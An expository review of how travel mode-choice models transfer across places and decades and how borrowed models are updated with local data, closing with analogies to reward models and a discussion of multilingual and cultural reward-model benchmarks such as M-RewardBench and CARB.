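The analyst has no data on changes and fits a model with minutes alone. In the first city, commuters change once for every 20 minutes of travel, so replacing changes with minutes/20 in the utility gives a time coefficient of −0.08. The same substitution gives different results in the other two cities.

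| City | Changes of vehicle | Fitted time coefficient | Added to the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | minutes/20 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Second | always 1 | −0.05 | −0.6 |
| Third | 3 − minutes/20 | −0.02 | −1.8 |

In the third city, the slow services are direct and the fast ones require changes, so commuters seem hardly to mind long trips if the model omits changes. In general, a fitted coefficient equals the variable's own coefficient plus the omitted variable's coefficient times the rate at which the two move together. If that rate differs between cities, the fitted coefficient won't transfer, even though commuters' tastes are the same.

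The first city's model can also mislead planners in that city. If they make a line ten minutes faster without removing any of the changes passengers have to make, the odds of taking it rise by 65%, but the model predicts a rise of 123%.

*Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models* points out that omitting a variable also changes the random error. More error means a lower scale, so all the coefficients shrink, even if the omitted variable is unrelated to the others. This doesn't happen in linear regression. If omitting the variable doubles the error variance, a time coefficient of −0.05 becomes about −0.035.

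### Two ways to have too much detail

Superfluous variables are less harmful in theory. According to the same paper, estimates of the other coefficients still approach their true values as the sample grows. In a finite sample, though, a useless parameter raises the log-likelihood on the original survey by about half a point on average and lowers it by about half a point on a new survey of the same size.

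This adds up quickly when analysts divide people into segments. A model with two constants, a time coefficient and a cost coefficient has four parameters. Fitting it separately to 24 groups (three income levels, four age levels and two sexes) raises that to 96. If the groups don't really differ, the segmented model will fit the original data about 46 points better than the single model and new data about 46 points worse.

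A more detailed model can also fit a real pattern that later changes. Suppose an old survey found that women rarely drove to work because few had a licence. A model with a separate constant for women would fit that survey well, and would also fit a second survey from the same year. Twenty years later, with more women in work and most of them licensed, the model would predict less driving because more workers were women, even though women were now driving more. A larger original survey would reduce the first kind of error but not this one.

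### What personal characteristics added

Koppelman and Wilmot worked out the effect of omitted variables algebraically and tested it in 1986 on three sectors of Washington. Adding relevant variables improved transfer roughly in proportion to how much they improved a model's fit in the new sector. The gain therefore depends on how much a variable matters in the new place, which a planner can't measure without local data. The 1986 test was fairly easy, since a variable that matters in one part of a city probably matters in the others.

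In Parody's Amherst study, a model that included commuters' personal characteristics predicted the response to higher parking charges substantially better than one that included only travel times and costs. In a 1979 analysis of commuting in San Francisco, Train also found that better-specified models gave better forecasts.

Fox and Hess infer that the characteristics helped by improving the estimates of the time and cost coefficients, because the mix of commuters can't have changed much over such short periods. Silman's results for Tel Aviv support this inference, since the time and cost coefficients became more statistically significant once personal characteristics were in the model. We would expect this from the omitted-variable argument. If richer commuters live farther out and care less about fares, the effects of distance, cost and wealth will be confounded in a model without income.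 Characteristics can also help more directly. For example, a model that includes car ownership can account for the fact that people without cars can't respond to a parking charge.

More detail about commuters does little to help a model predict their use of an option they have never had. The model in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* had 22 coefficients, including several for income, car ownership and the number of drivers in the household. To predict use of the new BART rail system, Train had to assume that its unmeasured qualities matched those of the bus. The model predicted that 7.5% of commuters in the sample (about 48 people) would walk to a station and take BART, but only 0.6% (four people) did.

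Train checked whether commuters valued time on board, waiting or walking differently for BART than for the bus, and found no significant difference. But a model fitted after BART opened had a significantly lower constant for BART reached on foot, so something unmeasured made this option less attractive than the bus. No variable in the earlier survey could have revealed it.

### Seven models of Toronto

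Badoe and Miller's Toronto experiment is the best-known test of whether more detailed models transfer better over a long period. They fitted seven versions of a commuting model to 1964 data and used each to predict choices in 1986. The simplest version used only market shares, intermediate versions combined constants with travel times and costs, and the most detailed had separate terms for many segments of the population.

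All seven versions failed the test of equal parameters, but the one with constants, times and costs still had a transfer index of 0.894 after 22 years. Fox and Hess give 0.132 as the index for market shares. That figure is doubtful if the reference model is the usual one, the 1986 market shares, because the local market-shares model is then identical to the reference and calculating the index requires dividing by zero. The 0.132 must come from a different reference model or belong to another version.

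The more finely segmented models had higher log-likelihoods but an index below 0.894. Fox and Hess suggest that these models may have over-fitted the 1964 data, and ask whether there is an optimum level of complexity for long-term forecasts. Badoe and Miller nevertheless concluded that better specification improves transfer.

The index compares each borrowed model with a local model of the same specification, and adding detail also improves the local model's fit. A lower index therefore doesn't show that the segmented models predicted 1986 less well. In Sydney, Fox used 1991 models to predict commuting in 2006. The simplest had an index of 0.90 and the most detailed 0.87, but the detailed model's log-likelihood on the 2006 trips was better by 353 points. For a planner choosing between the two, the detailed model is the better choice. The log-likelihoods of borrowed models on the same new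 data are a better guide for comparing specifications than their indices.

### Car ownership helped most

Fox's own tests give more consistent results. The table shows the index for a basic model, the same model with car ownership added, and a third version with further traveller characteristics.

| Transfer | Basic | With car ownership | With further characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, commuting, 1986 to 1996 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
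| Toronto, commuting, 1986 to 2006 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Toronto, commuting, 1996 to 2006 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Sydney, commuting, 1991 to 2006 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Sydney, other trips, 1991 to 2006 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Adding car ownership to the model raised the index in all 12 transfers between Toronto surveys, including those from later years to earlier ones. Adding the further characteristics raised it again wherever Fox could test them, but by much less. The Toronto models still had only 14 to 22 parameters and were fitted to at least 50,000 trips, so there was little danger of fitting noise.

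Fox split Sydney's other trips by purpose, fitting separate models for leisure, personal business and giving someone a lift. Together, these models improved the log-likelihood on the 2006 trips by 1,292 points, but they predicted mode shares no better.

All these tests favor detailed models because they use the later year's actual car ownership, which a real forecaster has to predict. Fox still thinks the gain in transferability justifies the extra work.

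How well a choice model transfers depends more on which details it includes than on how many. *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model* tested predictions of how passengers in Amsterdam would choose routes after a new metro line opened in 2018. Replacing separate travel attributes for each mode with generic ones made the predictions much worse. Accounting for overlap between routes improved the fit to the original data but did not clearly improve the predictions.

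Letting coefficients change over time is riskier. *Factors affecting temporal changes in mode choice model parameters* examined 288 combinations of formulas and variables for the Nagoya surveys, in which each coefficient depended on the year or on economic conditions. The formulas based on the year seriously over-fitted. A formula fitted to only four survey years can match every past change in a coefficient without capturing what caused the changes.

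### Does it help to let tastes vary?

A mixed logit model, which lets tastes vary between people, nearly always fits the original data better. Fox tested whether it also transfers better, using a model that let Toronto commuters differ in their sensitivity to cost and to time in a car. This improved the log-likelihood by 112 points for 1986 and 134 for 2006. Fox then used each year's model to predict the other year.

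| Transfer | Tastes | Log-likelihood on the new data | Typical error in mode shares | Typical error in round-trip distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 to 2006 | Fixed | −391,658 | 1.7 points | 1.6 km |
| 1986 to 2006 | Varying | −441,564 | 3.6 points | 4.1 km |
| 2006 to 1986 | Fixed | −287,147 | 3.1 points | 2.8 km |
| 2006 to 1986 | Varying | −287,143 | 3.1 points | 2.9 km |

Allowing tastes to vary made almost no difference to the transfer from 2006 to 1986, but it badly damaged the transfer from 1986 to 2006, where the mixed model did worse than even the crude reference model. Fox's thesis gives the loss as 44,526 points, although the two log-likelihoods it reports differ by 49,906. Either figure is very large, and Fox checked the calculation because it looked like an error.

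The mixed model also became less responsive to fuel prices. Applied to 2006, it predicted that a 10% rise in fuel costs would reduce the distance people drove by about 1.2%, while a mixed model fitted to 2006 predicted 2.4%. With fixed tastes, the transferred model predicted 1.9% and the model fitted to 2006 predicted 2.7%.

Fox suggests over-fitting as a possible explanation. If the 1986 mixed model did over-fit, it probably wasn't just fitting random noise. It had only one freely estimated measure of spread, because Fox had to tie the spread of the cost coefficient to its average to keep the coefficient negative. Adding one useless parameter would typically improve the fit by half a point, but the improvement was 112 points. The estimated spread in sensitivity to car time was wide in 1986 and narrow in 2006, so the model may have captured a real feature of the 1986 data that didn't last.

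The estimation method could also be at fault. Fox's software allowed at most 100 random draws per commuter, and he fitted the models to a sample of possible destinations, a shortcut nobody had proved valid for models with varying tastes.

Kavta and colleagues got a better result for shared electric vehicles, where a mixed logit from Amsterdam was the best model for Manchester. But they had re-estimated its scale and constants with Manchester data, while Fox transferred the taste distributions without re-estimating anything. The two results are compatible if a mixed model captures useful differences between people but needs local data to correct its overall level and scale. On this evidence, a planner without local data has no reason to expect a model with varying tastes to transfer better, and should at least compare its forecasts with those of a fixed-taste model.

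### What this suggests for flexible reward models

Since planners usually have no data from the future, Fox recommends setting aside part of the original survey and checking whether letting tastes vary in the model improves predictions for that part. This guards against fitting noise, but it can't show that a real pattern in 1986 will have disappeared by 2006, because the part set aside contains the same pattern.

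The same limit should apply to reward models, although this is an inference from the travel research. A neural network with billions of weights can learn far more patterns than a planner would specify, including surface cues such as length. Testing on held-out comparisons shows whether the network has merely memorised labels. But if the held-out raters come from the same pool and judge the same kinds of answers, a good fit to their choices is no evidence that the patterns hold in another pool.

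A very flexible network can still suffer from omitted variables, because it can't use information that isn't in its input. Most reward models see the prompt and the answer but nothing about the rater. In the earlier example of younger and older raters, a pool that was 80% young preferred answer X, but X narrowly lost in a population that was only 30% young. Adding more raters from the original pool would only have confirmed the preference for X.

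A more informative test would hold out a whole pool of raters. A developer with labels from five countries could train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat this for each country. If a larger network does better than a smaller one on new raters from the four training countries but not on raters from the fifth, its extra flexibility has probably helped it fit patterns specific to the training countries.

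## Which ways of updating a transferred choice model helped?

A planner who can survey a few hundred local travellers can use a borrowed model unchanged, fit a new model to the local data, or use that data to update the borrowed model. Updating seems like a good compromise because the old survey was large and the new one is relevant. There are several updating methods, which differ in how much of the old model they keep.

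### New constants and a new scale

The simplest method replaces only the constants:

utility = new constant + (old coefficients × variables)

It doesn't even require a survey, because counts of passengers and cars are enough. In the earlier example, a borrowed constant of −1.0 gave the bus 18% of trips in a city where its true share was 33%. The planner compares the odds, takes the logarithm of their ratio, and raises the constant by that amount:

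ln[(0.33/0.67) / (0.18/0.82)] = 0.8

This gives the correct constant of −0.2. When commuters face different travel times, one step isn't exact, so the planner repeats it until the shares match.

Transfer scaling, which Atherton and Ben-Akiva proposed in 1976, also estimates a multiplier for the other coefficients:

utility = new constant + scale × (old coefficients × variables)

Transfer scaling updates the constants and the scale because, as Sanko explains, no theory implies that either should transfer. Rossi and Bhat give an example in which a minute in a vehicle has a coefficient of −0.02, a minute of walking or waiting has a coefficient of −0.05, and the constant for public transport is −1.0. If the local data give a scale of 1.5 and a constant of −0.5, the two time coefficients become −0.03 and −0.075. A minute of walking or waiting is still as bad as two and a half minutes in a vehicle.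 Transfer scaling always preserves such ratios, so it can correct for noisier choices but not for a change in what people care about.

### Fitting one model to both surveys

Joint context estimation goes back to the original data. The analyst combines the old and new surveys and fits a single model in which the two groups share their taste coefficients but have separate constants and scales:

old group: utility = old constant + (shared coefficients × variables)

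new group: utility = new constant + scale × (shared coefficients × variables)

The computer finds the values that maximise the sum of the two log-likelihoods. Unlike transfer scaling, this lets the new trips influence the taste coefficients, although a much larger old survey will influence them far more.

The analyst can also test which coefficients the groups share and let the others differ. Rossi and Bhat note that if every coefficient and the error variance can differ, the old data contribute nothing and the result is a local model. Sharing also helps when the local survey didn't ask about a variable, because the analyst can take its coefficient from the old data if it's reasonable to assume the variable has the same effect in both places.

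### Averaging two estimates

Bayesian updating fits the same model separately to each survey and averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. For one coefficient, with SE for its standard error, the formula is

updated = (old/old SE² + new/new SE²) / (1/old SE² + 1/new SE²)

Sanko's estimates of the coefficient for an hour of travel in Nagoya illustrate the effect. The 1971 estimate is −0.606, with a standard error of 0.087, and the 1981 estimate is −1.81, with a standard error of 0.11 from 10,000 trips. A planner with only 400 trips would have a standard error about five times as large, or 0.55, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. If this small survey also gave −1.81, the old estimate would get a weight of 1/0.087², or 132, and the new one a weight of 1/0.55², or 3.3. The weighted average would be −0.64, almost the same as the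 1971 figure.

This average would be best if both surveys measured the same quantity. But the standard error of 0.087 describes only how precisely the old survey measured commuters' sensitivity in 1971. A larger survey that year would have reduced the standard error further, but it would not have reduced the difference between commuters in 1971 and those in 1981.

The combined transfer estimator, which Ben-Akiva and Bolduc published in 1987, allows for a real difference between the groups. It adds the squared gap between the two estimates to the old estimate's variance:

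old SE² is replaced by old SE² + (new − old)²

Here the gap is 1.204, so the old variance rises from 0.0076 to 1.457 and the old weight drops from 132 to 0.69. The new estimate now has 83% of the total weight, and the result is −1.60. The table also includes two variations.

| New estimate (standard error) | Bayesian updating | Combined estimator |
|---|---|---|
| −0.90 (0.55) | −0.61 | −0.68 |
| −1.81 (0.55) | −0.64 | −1.60 |
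| −1.81 (0.11) | −1.07 | −1.80 |

When the gap is small enough to be chance, as in the top row, the combined estimator stays near the old value. When the gap is large, it moves almost all the way to the new one. Bayesian updating doesn't respond to the gap. Even with 10,000 new trips, it ends up roughly halfway between the two surveys. (For a whole model, both methods also use the covariances between coefficients. Sanko's full calculation with 10,000 trips from each year gives −1.09 and −1.81.)

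The combined estimator treats the whole gap between the old and new estimates as a change in taste, even though some of it is the new survey's sampling error. If tastes hadn't changed, an estimate from 400 trips would still typically be off by about 0.55, and the combined estimator would give that noisy estimate about half the weight. In *The Combined Estimator Approach to Model Transferability and Updating*, Ben-Akiva, Bulduc and Pene (1995) describe the method's main benefit as lower variance. They show that its average squared error is lower than a purely local estimate's when the real difference between the contexts is fairly small, and they offer a test for whether it is worth using.

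The methods also differ in what the planner needs from whoever built the old model. Transfer scaling needs only the published coefficients. Bayesian updating and the combined estimator also need the coefficients' variances, and joint estimation needs the original survey data. Rossi and Bhat expect results to improve in that order, and expect a model estimated from a full local survey to do best.

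### Early gains over an unchanged model

In 1985, Koppelman, Kuah and Wilmot tested new constants and new scales for commuting models transferred between three sectors of Washington, and between Washington, Minneapolis-St. Paul and Baltimore. According to Rossi and Bhat, both within and between cities, new constants improved the transferred models substantially and a new scale added a smaller improvement. The updates needed only a small fraction of the data required for a complete local model, so the researchers thought updating might be the better choice for planners with little money.

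Gunn, Ben-Akiva and Bradley found similar gains for shopping and personal business trips in the Netherlands, as did Badoe and Miller for transfer over time in Toronto. Santoso and Tsunokawa compared new constants, transfer scaling, the combined estimator and Bayesian updating for Ho Chi Minh City, each with three sizes of local sample. All the methods except Bayesian updating generally produced significant improvements. Santoso and Tsunokawa recommended using at least 400 local observations.

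Bayesian updating had done better in earlier tests. Atherton and Ben-Akiva found it the best of three methods for New Bedford and Los Angeles, especially with a small local sample, and Galbraith and Hensher found it somewhat better than transfer scaling in Sydney. But in Atherton and Ben-Akiva's test, the Washington model worked well unchanged, so staying close to its coefficients did little harm. Atherton and Ben-Akiva argued that updating helps less when the original model transfers well, as Sanko and Morikawa (2010) recount in *Temporal transferability of updated alternative-specific constants in disaggregate mode choice models*.

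When Karasmaa transferred Helsinki's commuting model to Turku, joint estimation was generally the best method, particularly where the two cities' coefficients differed a lot. But the combined estimator was best when the Helsinki sample was large and the difference between the cities was small. Ranking the methods is therefore misleading without considering how much the two contexts differ.

### A harder test in Nagoya

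Most of these studies compared the updated model with the unchanged old one. But a planner who has collected data on 400 trips could also fit a local model to that data alone. Two studies in the 1990s compared updating with this alternative. Karasmaa and Pursula, in Helsinki, combined 2,428 observations from 1981 with 400 to 4,575 from 1988. Badoe and Miller, in Toronto, combined 8,066 observations from 1964 with 400 to 32,328 from 1986.

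In Helsinki, the local model and the combined estimator predicted about equally well, and both always beat the other three methods. The same was true in Toronto, except when the model included no personal characteristics and there were at most 800 new observations. In that case, joint estimation predicted best, followed by transfer scaling, the combined estimator and the local model.

Neither study was conclusive. Each had only two surveys, so the researchers tested their forecasts on the same year that supplied the new data. They also drew each small sample only once, so the results could be due to chance.

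Sanko's 2020 study of Nagoya fixed both problems. Sanko paired an older survey with a newer one, choosing from 1971, 1981 and 1991, and used the 2001 survey only to check the forecasts. The samples ranged from 100 to 10,000 trips, and the new sample was never larger than the old one, which gave 234 combinations of years and sample sizes. For each combination, Sanko drew the samples 1,000 times, applied transfer scaling, joint estimation, Bayesian updating and the combined estimator, and fitted a local model to the new trips alone. Sanko then compared the models' log-likelihoods on 10,000 trips from 2001.

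No updating method significantly beat the local model in any of the 234 combinations, but the local model significantly beat some of the methods. For example, with 10,000 trips from 1971, it was significantly better than joint estimation once there were 800 trips from 1981. In the significance tests, the local model ranked first, followed by the combined estimator, joint estimation, transfer scaling and Bayesian updating, and no method significantly beat one ranked above it.

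The table shows the forecasts from 10,000 trips in 1971 and 10,000 in 1981. The transfer index uses equal chances for every option as its reference. The time coefficients include each method's scale.

| Method | Time coefficient, per hour | Log-likelihood on 2001 trips | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 model unchanged | −0.61 | −6,522 | 0.48 |
| Bayesian updating | −1.09 | −5,776 | 0.69 |
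| Transfer scaling | −0.77 | −5,672 | 0.72 |
| Joint estimation | −1.92 | −5,317 | 0.83 |
| Combined estimator | −1.81 | −5,226 | 0.85 |
| 1981 model alone | −1.81 | −5,225 | 0.85 |

Transfer scaling did poorly because no single multiplier suited Nagoya. Between 1971 and 1981, the time coefficient tripled, while men's extra preference for the car rose by only a tenth. The best compromise, a scale of 1.27, left commuters' sensitivity to time far too low. Sanko's version of joint estimation avoided this by using separate scales for travel time (3.34) and personal characteristics (1.24).

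Bayesian updating produced a better time coefficient than transfer scaling but forecast worse overall. One likely reason is that it averages the constants as well as the coefficients. Its constant for the bus was −0.07, whereas the 1981 survey alone gave −0.39 and the 2001 survey gave −1.03. A larger 1971 sample made its forecasts worse because it gave the outdated coefficients more weight.

### When the old data still helped

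Sanko also counted how often each method gave the best forecast in the 1,000 repetitions. By this measure, old data were useful when the new sample was very small.

| Old and new surveys | New trips at which the local model was most often best | Most often best with fewer trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 and 1981 | 300 | Joint estimation |
| 1971 and 1991 | 300–400 | Joint estimation |
| 1981 and 1991 | 400–500 | Joint estimation with a small old sample, transfer scaling with a large one |

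These thresholds barely changed with the size of the old sample. Transfer scaling was most often the best method only for the 1981 and 1991 surveys, whose mode shares were more alike than those in the other two pairs. Neither the combined estimator nor Bayesian updating was ever the method that most often performed best.

A rough calculation may explain why the thresholds are in the hundreds. Each estimated parameter lowers the log-likelihood on a fresh sample of the same size by about half a point, so a model fitted to 100 new trips loses about 50 points per parameter on the 10,000 trips from 2001. The local model estimates eight parameters from the new trips, while joint estimation needs them mainly for two constants and two scales. Estimating four fewer parameters gains about 200 points with 100 new trips but only 50 with 400. In the full-sample results for 1971 and 1981, joint estimation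 was 92 points behind the local model. If that deficit were the same in small samples, the two would perform equally well at about 220 trips, not far from the threshold of 300. Transfer scaling estimates five fewer parameters than the local model but was 447 points behind, so it would do worse even with 100 trips. By the same calculation, a model with many more parameters would need a larger local sample before old data stopped being useful.

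A very small sample may also miss some groups entirely. Only 1.6% of Nagoya's commuters in 1981 were 65 or older, so about one in five samples of 100 would contain none of them, leaving no way to estimate the coefficient for that age group. Transfer scaling takes this coefficient from the old model. In Sanko's simulations, transfer scaling and joint estimation produced usable results more often than the local model did, and their forecasts varied less.

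Updating had no significant wins, but Sanko's test is strict. It requires one method to be better in at least 97.5% of the repeated samples, so a method that was better in 90% of them would fail despite being an attractive choice. This matters most for the smallest samples, where forecasts vary widely and updating can help most. With larger samples there is little doubt, because the local model was usually better, often significantly so.

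### Better than which alternative?

The early studies reported that updating worked, while Sanko found that it rarely did. These conclusions are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. On the 2001 trips, transfer scaling with the full 1971 and 1981 samples was 850 points better than the unchanged 1971 model, which is a reason to update, but 447 points worse than the 1981 model alone, which is a reason not to.

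Many early studies fitted local models, but mainly to measure the best achievable result. Koppelman and colleagues assumed that the planner couldn't afford enough data for one. That assumption is reasonable if the planner has only passenger counts, because a local model of individual choice can't be fitted to counts, and the real alternative to new constants is keeping the old ones. But once a few hundred trips are available, the updated model also has to outperform a small local model. Developers who adapt a reward model to new raters need the same baseline.

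Santoso and Tsunokawa recommended at least 400 observations for updating a transferred model, but in Nagoya, planners with about that many could do without the old data. The two cities' models differed, so the thresholds may not be comparable. Still, anyone who follows the recommendation should also fit a local model to the same observations and test both the updated and local models on held-out data.

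Sanko suggests that small, frequent surveys might be more useful than large ones every ten years. In one case, 500 recent trips gave a better forecast alone than combined with 10,000 older ones.

### Cases where updating beat a local model

Commuters' choices in Nagoya kept changing in much the same direction for thirty years, so data from 1971 tended to bias a forecast for 2001. Old data could be less misleading in other regions. In Toronto, for example, sensitivity to cost rose after 1986 but had returned to about its 1986 level by 2006.

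Updating helped more when Nohekhan and colleagues transferred their model of daily activities from Shiraz to Mashhad. Joint estimation was the best of the four methods for overall fit and for predicting the effects of policies. With more than 30% of the Mashhad sample, joint estimation and the combined estimator predicted better than the local model. They also cite a 2014 study in which Bowman and colleagues found that joint estimation on a large sample beat local estimation for a large activity model for US regions.

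Sample size had opposite effects in the two studies. In Sanko's Nagoya study, the old data were useful only when the new sample was small, whereas in Mashhad updating overtook the local model when the new sample was large. One possible reason is that Nohekhan and colleagues used a more complicated model, with ten activities and many coefficients, so the extra data from Shiraz may have helped more. Another is that they predicted the behaviour of Mashhad residents in the same survey that supplied the new data, while Sanko predicted behaviour ten or twenty years after the newer survey.

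Xie and colleagues also report success updating mixed logit models, which are hard to fit to small samples. Their method starts from the old model's parameters, updates them repeatedly with the new data, and stops before they fully converge, to avoid fitting noise. In two case studies, it predicted better than the unchanged model, a model fitted from random starting values, and the same procedure without early stopping. It also tended to give coefficients with plausible signs and sizes, even in small samples.

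Together with Sanko's results, these studies suggest that old data help most when the model has many parameters or the two contexts are similar. This is still a conjecture, because no study has varied these factors separately.

### Letting coefficients follow the economy

All the methods so far mix old and new behaviour, even if the behaviour has a clear trend. If a coefficient was −0.6 in 1971 and −1.8 in 1981, a planner forecasting 2001 might expect it to move further from the 1971 value. Sanko's 2022 study therefore used the older survey to estimate a trend, by letting every coefficient depend on Japan's GDP per person:

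coefficient = base + slope × GDP per person

With two surveys, the line for each coefficient passes through both estimates, so the model fits the two years just as well as two separate models would. Only its forecasts are different. The table compares forecasts for 2001 made with 10,000 trips from each survey.

| Surveys | Log-likelihood, newer survey alone | Log-likelihood, GDP model | Time coefficient the GDP model predicts for 2001 |
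|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 and 1981 | −5,225 | −4,997 | −4.3 |
| 1971 and 1991 | −4,802 | −4,764 | −1.7 |
| 1981 and 1991 | −4,802 | −4,780 | −1.6 |

The GDP model forecast better for all three pairs of years. Sanko tested it on 432 combinations of years and sample sizes, this time including some with a larger new sample than old. The improvement was statistically significant when both surveys had 2,000 trips or both had 10,000, and with some unequal samples. The newer survey alone was significantly better in only one combination, with 100 trips from 1971 and 200 from 1981. The GDP model achieved what none of the conventional methods did on the same data, but a planner with only 100 or 200 recent trips can't count on it.

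The largest gain came from the 1971 and 1981 surveys, where the GDP model reduced the error in the predicted car share by about eight percentage points. It predicted much of the shift towards driving. For a woman aged 20 to 64 commuting outside Nagoya City, the car's advantage over an equally fast train was 0.12 in 1981. The GDP model predicted 0.90 for 2001, and the actual figure was 1.07.

The GDP model's time coefficient was much less accurate. GDP per person rose from 1.73 million yen in 1971 to 2.39 million in 1981 and 3.75 million in 2001. Extending the line through the 1971 and 1981 coefficients to the 2001 GDP gives −4.3, but the actual coefficient was −2.60. The 1981 estimate of −1.81 was closer. A planner who used the GDP model to decide whether to build a faster railway would have greatly overestimated how many commuters the railway would attract, even though the model's overall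 forecast was better.

Extending a line so far also magnifies sampling error. GDP per person rose by 0.66 million yen from 1971 to 1981, and the forecast extends the line to 2.02 million above the 1971 level, about three times as far. Any error in the 1981 estimate therefore roughly triples in the forecast. With 400 trips from 1981, the standard error would grow from 0.55 to about 1.7. With the 1971 and 1991 surveys, an error in the later estimate grows by a factor of only 1.1, because GDP per person had almost reached its 2001 level by 1991. Sanko likewise found that the method did best with the surveys that were furthest apart.

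These tests used the actual GDP for 2001, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. A planner in 1991 who expected the growth of the 1980s to continue would have predicted 4.69 million yen per person instead of the actual 3.75 million. With the 1971 and 1991 surveys, this mistake would have raised the predicted car constant from 0.47 to 1.22, when the correct value was 0.56. Sanko reports that an earlier sensitivity analysis, with full samples from all three surveys, found the method practical.

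The way GDP was chosen makes the results look somewhat better than they should. Sanko settled on a linear function of GDP after earlier studies had compared many alternatives by how well they forecast the same 2001 survey. The 2022 tests therefore don't show how well a planner could forecast if they had to choose the function in advance. A test in another region, with the function fixed beforehand, would be more convincing.

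### How long updated constants last

Sanko and Morikawa examined whether constants adjusted to local conditions in 1971 still suited the same places in 1991. They divided the Nagoya metropolitan area into 86 zones and fitted a model of the choice between car and public transport to 10,000 trips from 1971. They then estimated a new constant for each pair of zones, once with 1971 trips and once with 1991 trips, and kept the model's other coefficients unchanged. The table covers the 515 pairs with at least 50 trips in both years.

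| Trips between zones | Constant shifted towards public transport | Constant shifted towards the car | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in Nagoya City | 39 | 9 | 63 |
| One in Nagoya City | 89 | 22 | 79 |
| Neither in Nagoya City | 3 | 138 | 73 |

The constants changed significantly in 300 of the 515 pairs, whereas chance alone would produce about 26. Some of the other 215 may also have changed, since 50 trips are too few to detect a small shift.

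Even so, most of the local adjustments still helped after twenty years. In 332 of the 515 pairs, the constant estimated for that pair in 1971 predicted the 1991 trips better than the constant for the whole region did, and in the other 183 it predicted them worse.

The constants changed in fairly systematic directions, towards public transport on trips to, from or within the city and towards the car almost everywhere else. A planner in 1971 who expected both trends could have adjusted the constants in the right direction, though not by the right amount.

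Sanko and Morikawa also used a regression to try to explain why the constants changed. Constants moved further towards public transport where driving had taken longer in 1971, and towards the car where driving had since become more than five minutes faster. They suggest that past conditions have a lasting influence on how people travel. A simpler possible explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that people's aversion to travel time changed. Because they held all other coefficients at their 1971 values, any such change would have shown up in the constants, by an amount that varied with the length of the trip. Some of the constants that seem to no longer hold after twenty years may therefore reflect an outdated time coefficient.

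## Do reward models transfer between countries and cultures?

Testing a reward model in another country requires new judgements from people who live there. Translating an existing English dataset is much cheaper, so much of the published evidence about other cultures shows only how well reward models transfer to other languages.

### The same judgements in 23 languages

The main translated test is *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024). It is based on RewardBench, an English benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The researchers used Google Translate to translate about 2,900 items into 23 languages and kept the English labels. They tested 25 models. Some were ordinary reward models that output a score, some were language models trained with direct preference optimisation, and some were chatbots asked to name the better answer.

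Outside English, the chatbots lost 3 points of accuracy on average and the other models more than 8. Accuracy was generally higher in languages with more text to train on, and better translation software raised it by one to three points. These patterns suggest that the models process some languages less well than others. They don't show whether people in Turkey want different answers from people in the United States, because every Turkish item kept the label of its English original. Gureja and colleagues also removed prompts built on English-specific concepts, and people may have been most likely to disagree about those.

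The language gap has narrowed since then. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used a reward model built on a multilingual language model but trained only on English preference data. The reward model scored 88.2% across the 23 languages, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 test.

Language alone can still make a large difference to weaker models. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's choices with those of the reward implied by an English-trained Llama 3 model, using 100 pairs of answers per language. The two agreed on 71% of English pairs but only 54% to 57% of pairs in Spanish, Russian, German and French. Agreement rose to between 61% and 69% when the model saw the prompt in English and the answers in the original language, but this method had an advantage because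 it had also been used to select the pairs. Translating the answers into English reduced agreement to below 50%. GPT-4o was the judge throughout, so none of these differences can come from a change of raters.

In one small part of M-RewardBench, new annotators who were native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judged a sample of the translated items. They agreed with the original labels 80% to 87% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues classed these as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels to fit what the safety items were meant to test. After this and other corrections, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%.

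The correction makes sense as a check on the translations. But a dislike of refusals is the kind of difference between rater populations that a transfer test should detect, and the researchers removed it as noise. To find out whether it was noise or a real difference, they would have needed English speakers to judge the same items again, since English speakers may also disagree with the original labels.

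### Knowing a culture's norms

Two newer benchmarks test culture directly, but neither relies mainly on the preferences of people from the cultures concerned.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark called CARB, with 8,576 questions covering ten cultures, each in its own language. Every question has one right answer and three wrong ones. Strong language models wrote the right answers using a reference text about the correct culture, and other models wrote the wrong answers using deliberately mismatched references, so the labels come from how the answers were produced. Three human annotators checked 200 questions per culture, with over 80% agreement, and GPT-4o checked the full set.

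Random guessing would score 25%. The best model, a large Qwen3 chatbot, scored 76.5%, and the best ordinary reward model scored 73.0%. The Qwen3 model scored lower in English (71.5%) than in German (83.4%), but the questions differ between cultures, so the gap doesn't prove that it understands Germans better.

CARB also provides the best evidence that translated tests miss something. It used 17 reward models to train the same language model, then tested each resulting model on cultural tasks. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while their M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%, which could easily be chance.

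Zhang, Chen and colleagues then looked at what the models' scores respond to. They took 100 questions about everyday customs for each of the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish cultures and altered the answers in four ways:

- They changed the custom itself but left the name of the culture in place.
- They removed the name of the culture.
- They translated the answer into another language.
- They rephrased it.

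Only the first change should matter much. The best ordinary reward model and the two best chatbots responded mainly to the custom, but the other four reward models and three chatbots responded more to the surface changes. According to the abstract, reward models rely mainly on surface features, but the detailed results support this only for the weaker ones. This is a serious problem for those models, because training a chatbot with one that gives more credit for the word "Chinese" than for the Chinese custom could produce a chatbot that mentions China often and gets the custom wrong.

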